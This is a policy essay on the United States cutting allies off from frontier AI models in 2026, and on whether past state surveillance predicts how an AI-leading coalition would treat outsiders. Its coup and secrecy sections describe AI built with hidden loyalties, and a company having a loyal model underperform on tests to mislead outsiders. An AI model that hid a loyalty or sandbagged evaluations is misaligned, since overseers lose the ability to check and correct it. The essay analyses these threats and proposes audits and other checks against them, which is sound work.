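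Critics will recognise the drift from defence to attack in those few months, although spying on rivals has always been part of the NSA's job. When a bank is expelled from SWIFT, the Treasury can lose its view of that bank. Withholding Mythos, by contrast, makes spying easier, because the model finds the flaws that spies use to get in. A foreign bank or ministry that cannot use it will repair fewer flaws, and an agency that can use it will have more ways in. A state that controls such a model therefore has an extra motive to keep it from countries it wants to spy on.

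Nobody has shown that this motive played any part in June. The NSA's loss of access suggests it didn't, since a government trying to preserve a spying advantage would be unlikely to take the tool from its own spies. The cutoff looks more like the result of haste. But Lutnick's department could avoid the same mistake next time, now that it has experience restoring access to American organisations first.

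### What allies asked for

The cut-off reached the other members of the Five Eyes, America's closest intelligence partners. According to Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*, it also interrupted the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, while it was evaluating the models concerned. The EU had negotiated for weeks over Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the EU got an offer in early June and lost it within days.

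Three days after the order, G7 leaders met at Evian in France. According to diplomats cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), delegates at the opening dinner raised with Lutnick an exemption that would give a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to the American models despite the ban. The leaders announced no such scheme at the summit. Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026) reports President Emmanuel Macron of France's argument that wider access was in America's own interest because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment.

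Macron's argument has some force, and invented numbers show where it stops. Suppose a bank gains 100 a year from an American model and 90 from a local one, and that losing the American model suddenly would cost it 200. It should stay with the American model as long as

100 − (chance of a cut-off that year × 200) > 90

which holds while the chance is below 5%. One cut-off could easily push the bank's estimate above that. But if the local model is worth only 40, the bank should stay until the chance reaches 30%. Customers therefore punish an unreliable supplier when the alternatives are nearly as good, and put up with it when they are not. In June the alternatives were fairly good. Anthropic's other models kept working, and the European Commission could use a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 built for cybersecurity. A club far ahead of everyone else would have much less to fear from its customers.

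NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. By then the order had ended, but allies still had reason to complain because Washington had also limited OpenAI's newest model to a small group of approved American firms. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* cites a *Politico* report, published before the meeting, that the closing statement would mention AI and cyber security only briefly. A former head of NATO cyber policy said that allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they disagree, and expected them to talk informally at the summit. Jeanne Shaheen, an American senator, planned to attend partly to assure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access to models.

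Other officials reacted by planning to depend less on the United States. Henna Virkkunen, the EU official in charge of technological sovereignty, called the cut-off "another wake-up call". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a group of British companies, including BAE Systems, that intends to build a fully British frontier model. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, counts about 135 government-funded national AI projects in 46 countries, many of which began before the June order.

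Cameron Kerry, who was acting secretary of commerce when Edward Snowden's documents appeared in 2013, saw the same reaction then. Europeans moved data to European companies, and Merkel called for a European internet. He thinks that in both episodes the United States treated its allies as adversaries and encouraged them to respond in kind. His comparison supports the critics in one respect, since the spying and the cut-off did similar damage to trust. But Europe still depended on American technology companies after the reaction of 2013, so there is reason to doubt that the projects of 2026 will free it from American AI.

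### Where allied access stands

Europe regained access to Mythos slowly. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got Mythos 5 only in September, three months after Anthropic had released it to selected partners. Everyone else's access depended on Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had extended in June to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that the White House had blocked an earlier expansion to some 70 more companies, for security reasons and because it doubted that Anthropic had enough computers to serve them.

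Britain's access to American models shrank again in the same month that ENISA's grew. The White House asked American developers not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models before the US government had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic restricted the institute's access to its next model, Mythos 5.1. On 11 October the *Daily Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its position. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) interprets it as a sign of a softer American stance on international work on AI safety.

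The British institute is one of the few bodies outside the United States that can test the capabilities of American models before release. Through June and September, it could do so only when Washington allowed it. Even competent inspectors are a weak check if the government they inspect can suspend their access. An AI club that promised inspections to outsiders would have to make them harder to suspend than the institute's access was.

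In September, Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) still called for rules on when Washington may withdraw an ally's access and how much warning it must give. The article expects allies to get different tiers of American AI, much as they receive different versions of American weapons. A fighter aircraft stays roughly as delivered, but the supplier of a hosted model can weaken it or end the service at any time. Allies have some leverage in return. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* lists Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea as important suppliers of chips or chipmaking machines, and found that export controls on frontier AI could not work without those countries.

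### Coercion or a safety measure

Whether the order coerced anybody depends on what Washington demanded and from whom. No government that lost access in June has reported a demand. The order ended when Anthropic accepted conditions, and Fable then returned to users everywhere, including in countries that had offered Washington nothing. To use the models as leverage over France, officials would have had to demand something from France and withhold French access until it complied.

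The pressure on the company looks much more like coercion. According to Sacks, officials made a demand, Anthropic refused, and the government then shut down Anthropic's best product. Eighteen days later the company had trained a stricter filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised the government closer cooperation on later models. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Coercion is usually defined as something that happens between states, so this would not count. Foreign customers suffered because of a dispute they had no part in and could not have ended by making concessions.

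The safety explanation for the order also has problems. Officials objected to a jailbreak that bypassed Fable's filters, but the order also covered Mythos, which had fewer filters to bypass and was available only to vetted organisations. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. When the government relented, it restored American organisations' access to Mythos first, while vetted foreign ones waited. Fortune (2026) quotes Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, who saw the order as "inaugurating an era" in which the United States uses its AI as a weapon against allies.

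The choice of legal tool could explain much of this. Officials who wanted a model withdrawn quickly, and had no general power to ban it, had no other tool as fast as export law, which concerns foreigners. This explanation fits the 12 June order quite well. It fits the September request about Britain less well, because the White House then put American review first as a matter of principle. Concern about China would be another reason to control Mythos by nationality, although reports of that concern remain unconfirmed.

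Some evidence suggests a broader policy of trading access for cooperation. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* describes models and chips as new instruments of American influence. It notes that the EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, in the last week of June, while the White House was still restricting the EU's access. A few days later, a European Commission spokesman said the EU's laws were "not up for negotiation", which suggests that Brussels expected a request to change them. But nobody has shown that the EU signed to get the models back. A trusted-partners scheme would have made such a trade easy, because the US government could have asked for something in return for exemptions.

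The June order was probably a safety measure that officials took hastily during a feud with the company. It is weak evidence that the United States wants to coerce its allies with AI, but much stronger evidence that the country could do so, since a single department cut off customers across the world within hours without needing anyone else's agreement. In Froman's words, the United States showed control of a chokepoint it can "open or close as it sees fit". Outsiders have reason to take that power seriously whatever Lutnick intended, because the first expulsion of Iranian banks from SWIFT also had broad support, and Washington later repeated it without that support.

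### Whether China could do the same

China is the other large supplier of AI, and an American cut-off gives foreign customers a reason to turn to it. Switching would protect them better if they ran their own copies of Chinese models than if they used a service hosted in China, because a government can stop a service on its own territory much more easily than it can recall a copy.

Many foreigners use Chinese models as open weights, files that anyone can download and run on their own computers, so Beijing cannot switch off their copies. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and that Singapore's national AI programme builds on them.

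Beijing could withhold the next model. If a Chinese company needed a licence to install a new model in a foreign data centre, or stopped publishing its weights, Singapore would keep the models it had while the best ones improved elsewhere. This pressure would take months rather than hours to work, leaving time to change suppliers. Beijing has used an export list this way before. In August 2020 it restricted exports of recommendation algorithms while the American government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, which gave China a say over the sale.

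China might also order its companies to cut off foreign users without any export list, as Washington did with little legal basis. But for now fewer countries depend on models hosted in China than on American ones, and China's near-monopoly of refined rare earths gives it far stronger leverage. Restricting Chinese AI could also tend to strengthen Washington's hold over countries that fear an American cut-off, because freely available Chinese models are their main fallback. As in the example of the bank, a customer with a worse fallback will tolerate more risk.

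## Which features of transformative AI keep or break the comparison

Switching off a hosted model hurts foreign customers only as much as they need that model. A government with transformative AI would have many more ways to act on other countries, which is the main reason to doubt that the surveillance record predicts how an AI club would behave. But transformative AI differs from spying in several ways. Some could lead a club to treat outsiders worse than spying states have treated their targets, which would make the record too reassuring, while others could lead it to treat them better, which would make the record too alarming.

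Much of the writing on this subject concerns superintelligence, the extreme case of transformative AI, which would be vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Milder versions could have milder effects. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading country would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage, because others could keep up.

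### From learning to acting

Codebreakers only supply information, whereas a transformative AI system could both read intercepted messages and do much of the work of acting on them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could seize a country, lists weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking among the abilities that would help most. It estimates that by 2030 one AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a person. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers.

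That estimate assumes that AI uses computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. If AI needed a hundred times as much computing power, the figure would fall to between 50 and 500 million workers, still far more than any intelligence agency or army employs.

The change is clearest so far in hacking. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, warns that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Mythos Preview, Beijing would have had first access to a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. It adds that a state could deploy a new capability like this within weeks. Anthropic offers this as a reason for democracies to stay ahead, but a country outside the democratic coalition could read it as a description of what Washington already has.

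Hacking has rarely won concessions, but that record would understate how often a government could win them if it could also use AI to design weapons and staff an army.

### How large a lead would decide a war

In *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years might be as decisive as the American-led coalition's lead in the 1991 Gulf War. He puts the coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

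A century of progress in ten years means ten years' worth of progress every year. At that pace, a lead of two or three years matches the coalition's advantage over Iraq, but a lead of seven months is worth only about six years of progress. For seven months to be worth 20 years, progress would have to run about 34 times as fast as normal. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be enough if AI improves itself very quickly, and much of his case depends on that speed. An army also needs factories and materials to build the weapons its AI designs, though he expects robots to speed that up too.

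A decisive advantage over another great power would require defeating its nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks better sensors could find hidden submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. He doesn't show that any of these would be reliable, and the attacker would need them to be extremely reliable. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and a surprise attack destroys each with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is

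0.99^200 ≈ 13%

If missile defences then stopped nine in ten of the survivors, there would still be about an 18% chance that at least one warhead got through. Few governments would take that risk to win a dispute, but one that believed its survival was at stake might.

### Winning battles without getting one's way

Military superiority has often failed to give states the political results they wanted. Weisiger (2025) makes this case most fully in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. He accepts that a military with human-level AI would be stronger, but doubts that it could win as easily or gain as much as people expect.

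His argument begins with the unpredictability of war. Armies vary what they do so that nobody can anticipate them. In rock-paper-scissors, even a perfect player wins only a third of the time against an opponent who chooses at random. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 was brilliant but also a gamble, since French and British generals could have cut off the attacking force if they had understood the plan sooner. AI might pick the best gamble without removing the risk.

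Opponents also adapt. Both sides in Ukraine have answered drones with jamming and netting. Heavy firepower quickly destroys advanced equipment at the front, so what a clever military can do is limited by how fast its country can replace that equipment. Weisiger expects AI to help defenders too, by making prepared positions more dangerous to approach. He doubts that AI could hack into networks with no outside connection, although the Stuxnet worm did reach Iranian centrifuges cut off from the internet, apparently on portable drives.

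A government may not get what it wants even if its army wins. The United States failed in Iraq and Afghanistan despite its military strength, and nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons. AI-written propaganda might backfire, because people may resist a message more strongly if they suspect a foreign machine wrote it.

This is a strong argument against expecting a club to rule the world soon after taking the lead. But it applies much better to great powers than to small outsiders. Weisiger himself expects AI to widen the gap between militaries that use it well and those that don't, and he cites the Iraq War as a warning to weak armies that fight strong ones conventionally. The rock-paper-scissors comparison also holds only while both sides have the same three moves, and a club might invent new ones.

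Some of the limits he describes came from depending on people. The US government needed voters' support to keep soldiers in Afghanistan, and it relied on an Afghan army that collapsed in 2021. Aschenbrenner imagines robotic police that obey one leader completely. An occupier with such a force would need far less patience from voters at home and far fewer local allies.

A state can also do great harm without getting its way. Saddam Hussein's government fell within three weeks of the 2003 invasion, and the failure of American plans did not make the years of violence that followed any less terrible for Iraqis. Some aims also don't require governing anyone. A club that wanted a poor country's undersea gas field, for example, would not need the support of its people.

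### People who can refuse

Spying agencies needed large staffs, and a few employees objected, as Witness K did over the bugging of Timor-Leste's cabinet. Forethought argues that the same dependence limits all political power. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and mature democracies seldom have coups partly because soldiers are loyal to their institutions and expect other soldiers to be. Anthropic, writing about China, similarly says the need for human enforcers has limited authoritarian rule.

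Advanced AI could remove this limit in three ways, according to Forethought:

- A leader could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey only that leader.
- Someone who controls AI development could build systems with a hidden loyalty. An executive might order AI researchers to put it into the next generation of models, which would pass it on, until an army bought weapons that contained it.
- A few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves, and use it to plan, hack or design weapons while everyone else had something weaker.

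A plotter would not need to automate a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. If AI controlled enough weapons, the plotter might give the AI orders, exploit a loyalty hidden in it, hack it, or quickly build a new force in secret.

Forethought is mainly concerned with citizens losing control of their own government, but outsiders have reasons to worry too. An agency staffed mostly by AI would have fewer people who might leak. If one person seized power in the club's leading member, that person would inherit whatever power the club had over everyone else. Automation would also weaken one of Belfield's arguments for an allied project, that a leader planning a surprise attack would have to win over many people in secret.

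All three routes require AI well beyond the systems of April 2025, when Forethought published its report, and the first two also require governments or armies to depend on that AI, so the danger is not immediate. AI could also be trained to reject illegal orders, and every copy would then apply that rule every time, while very few human employees have ever refused such orders. Forethought recommends building AI this way but sees difficulties, because authorities may disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis and a head of state can claim a legitimate right to be obeyed.

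A model that faithfully followed American law would refuse to help with a coup in Washington but would still help spy on Brazilians, because American law allows that. Unless someone writes protections for foreigners into the rules, AI would be less likely to object to spying on them than Witness K was. The surveillance record is therefore far too reassuring about this feature, probably more so than about any other.

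### Rivals who could strike first

Great powers might stop a club before it got that far. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predict a system that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modelled loosely on nuclear deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument runs as follows:

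1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could threaten every other state's survival. If it lost control of the system, everyone would still be in danger.
2. Rivals would therefore watch its AI projects closely, and they could see a good deal, because data centres are huge and hot and companies guard their secrets poorly.
3. If a project seemed likely to succeed, rivals would first warn, then secretly spoil its training runs, and finally, if necessary, attack its buildings.
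4. A government that expected this would not try to win sole control, and might accept inspections instead.

In this system, espionage becomes the outside check on a club. Spying, which critics hold against great powers, would let those powers' rivals see a bid for dominance in time to respond.

The threat of sabotage can check AI projects only under demanding conditions. The conditions listed in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) include clear limits that others can monitor, the ability to sabotage, and leaders willing to do it. Security at AI projects would also have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments in.

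Some critics doubt that anyone would carry out the threat. Mazarr's RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He thinks intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. He and two colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that progress towards superintelligence is hard to observe.

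Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the danger comes from the race itself. States would be tempted to sabotage one another with or without MAIM, and agreed warnings and limits would make that less chaotic. They specifically propose a limit on fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. Critics objected that this stage might last only days or weeks, too short for anyone to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. They also don't think limits have to be exact. Nobody has taken down the American power grid by hacking, although Washington has never said precisely what would provoke it to retaliate.

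An example with invented numbers shows why uncertainty matters so much. Suppose a government rates the harm from domination by a rival at 100, from a war at 300, and from sabotage itself at 5, and sabotage has a 10% chance of starting that war. The expected harm from sabotage is then 5 + 30 = 35, so it makes sense only if the chance that the rival's project ends in domination is above 35%. If the chance of war is 2%, the threshold falls to 11%. Governments may differ by more than this in their estimates of both probabilities, so one might sabotage a rival too early and another might wait too long.

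The check may also weaken over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better chips and algorithms will make any such system temporary, presumably because smaller projects are harder to find. Other strategists would weaken it deliberately. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, and Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and defending data centres. They want to make war less likely, and these measures may well do so. But rivals could not easily stop a club whose data centres could survive sabotage, so Mazarr would add formal promises of restraint and visible restraint in how the United States used new abilities.

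The surveillance record somewhat overstates the danger an AI club poses to a great power, which could damage the club's data centres more easily than it could stop the NSA from listening. Kenya does not have that option. If the United States and China joined the same club, even the largest outsiders would have few powerful friends to damage the data centres for them.

### Whether the lead lasts

The United States kept its lead in signals intelligence for decades, partly because so much of the world's traffic passed through American networks. Its AI models have so far been only months ahead. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months.

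Several measures suggest that the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed during 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap fell to 6% in June, from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in a test of front-end coding in July. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state newspaper with an interest in the result, put the gap at about 3% in October. But according to Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (2026), published in late November, export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

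These figures cover models that outsiders can test. Forethought notes that companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, so the leaders are probably further ahead than the comparisons suggest.

Outsiders without AI companies of their own have benefited from the race to catch up with the leading developers. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models private. If so, open-weight models will become a worse fallback for outsiders.

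Chinese companies have kept the gap small with far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu combined. Anthropic attributes the small gap to talent, loopholes in export controls, and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. It argues that closing those routes could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. More computing power would also allow more experiments, and better models would help build their successors, which would make the lead durable.

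Whether a lead compounds depends on how AI speeds up research. Suppose AI makes research three times as fast once it reaches a certain level, and one country reaches that level seven months before its rival. In those seven months it does as much research as it would have done in 21 months at the old pace. But if the rival then speeds up equally, the gap stays at seven months on the calendar. It keeps growing only if each improvement speeds up the next one, or if the leader can keep the rival from copying or buying what it needs.

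Rivals have been catching up so far, which suggests that the surveillance record overstates how long an AI club's lead would last. But they have done so without an AI club in place, and a main purpose of the proposed coalition of democracies is to close the routes they used. Even the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic hopes for would equal 10 to 20 years of military progress at the pace Aschenbrenner forecasts.

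### What use costs, and who can see it

A government can lose a source by acting openly on an intercepted message, but a club wouldn't lose an AI model by using it, even to plan a thousand operations.

A software flaw that AI finds is much less useful once the victim has found and repaired it, and models also help with the repairs. Anthropic says that Firefox, using Mythos Preview, fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. But a club that kept such models to itself could keep finding new flaws to replace those it had used, so it would have less need to protect any one of them. Protecting a source was one of the few reasons spies had to hold back against weak countries. The surveillance record is therefore too reassuring about how the club would behave.

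Secrecy has changed less, so the record is a fair guide to it. Foreign governments can see large data centres, which Hendrycks and Khoja say are hard to build underground, whereas nobody saw the weaknesses in Crypto AG's machines for decades. Activity inside the data centres is easier to hide. Forethought warns that a company's leaders could even tell a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimated it. A targeted country might see the effects of an AI-planned cyberattack or influence campaign without knowing who was responsible, as with many operations today.

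### Duties on paper

Governments that spied on foreigners had accepted few written duties towards them, but members of an AI club could accept some. Katzke and Futerman think an agreement on superintelligence would be easy to verify, because a project to build superintelligence would look very different from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy. The present industry doesn't fit that description well, since Fable and Mythos were versions of the same model, one for the public and the other for security specialists. Even if inspectors could count a club's chips, they might not learn what the club was doing to a particular outsider.

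Treaties can also end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys eight arrangements on weapons and the environment and finds that they mainly set out how one state may leave, not when the whole treaty ends. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003. A club's written promises would make its conduct better than the surveillance record suggests only if outsiders could check them and members could not easily abandon them.

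### Rules that would put restraints back

Forethought recommends sharing strong AI with several independent groups so that no small circle has capabilities others can't match. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person could direct enough of it to stage a coup. This would partly restore the need for other people's consent. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that spreading AI that can hack or design viruses would make catastrophic attacks easier, so a club could not simply share everything. It could give more groups AI that finds and repairs software flaws, which would take away some of its own means of spying. Sharing only among a member's own agencies would protect its citizens but do little for foreigners.

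Outside audits could catch hidden loyalties if the auditors could examine models, training data and code. Forethought warns that auditors with weaker AI than the company they inspect may miss what it has hidden. Auditors would also need access that the inspected government could not suspend, which Britain's testing institute did not have in 2026. Finke describes a stronger check, proposed by some researchers, in which each party to an agreement would hold a key to the others' AI infrastructure and could stop development by withholding it.

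A club could also give outsiders a voice by letting countries outside it choose who holds one of the keys. An advisory seat that gave them nothing to withhold would probably achieve little. Europe got a say over how the US Treasury searched SWIFT messages only after SWIFT had moved the data back to Europe. Members would dislike this arrangement, since an outsider might withhold the key to extract money or favours. Requiring several outside countries to agree before anyone could use the key would make that harder.

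Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation works out under what conditions the agreement's limits could safely be relaxed. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave earlier with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, and members would need time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

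Outsiders would want notice too. Four months' notice would have let many of the foreign customers who lost access to Fable in June 2026 move to another supplier. But it would also keep a dangerous model available for longer, so the rule would need an exception for emergencies, and governments tend to stretch such exceptions.

A fixed term would force members to justify their restrictions on outsiders at each renewal, much as Section 702's expiry dates gave American agencies a reason to improve. But if the members' duties towards outsiders expired at the same time, a club that was far ahead by then would have little reason to accept those duties again. A treaty could avoid this by making the duties last longer than the restrictions.

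The table gives a verdict on each feature for a club that has adopted none of these rules, except in the last row.

| Feature | State spying | Transformative AI | The surveillance record is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information or action | Mostly information | Also labour, weapons and cyberattack | Too reassuring |
| Need for willing people | Large staffs, a few of whom objected | Very few people, if AI obeys one leader | Far too reassuring |
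| Outsiders' power to match or strike back | Great powers could spy back; small states could do little | Great powers might sabotage data centres; small states could not | Somewhat too alarming for great powers, a fair guide for small states |
| Whether use exhausts it | Open use could cost a source | Models survive use; individual software flaws do not | Too reassuring |
| Whether the lead lasts | Lasted for decades | Months so far, but could compound | Too alarming so far; too reassuring if the lead compounds |
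| Secrecy | Targets rarely knew | Data centres are visible; their use is not | A fair guide |
| Written duties | Few towards foreigners | Possible by treaty | Too alarming if outsiders can check the duties; otherwise a fair guide |
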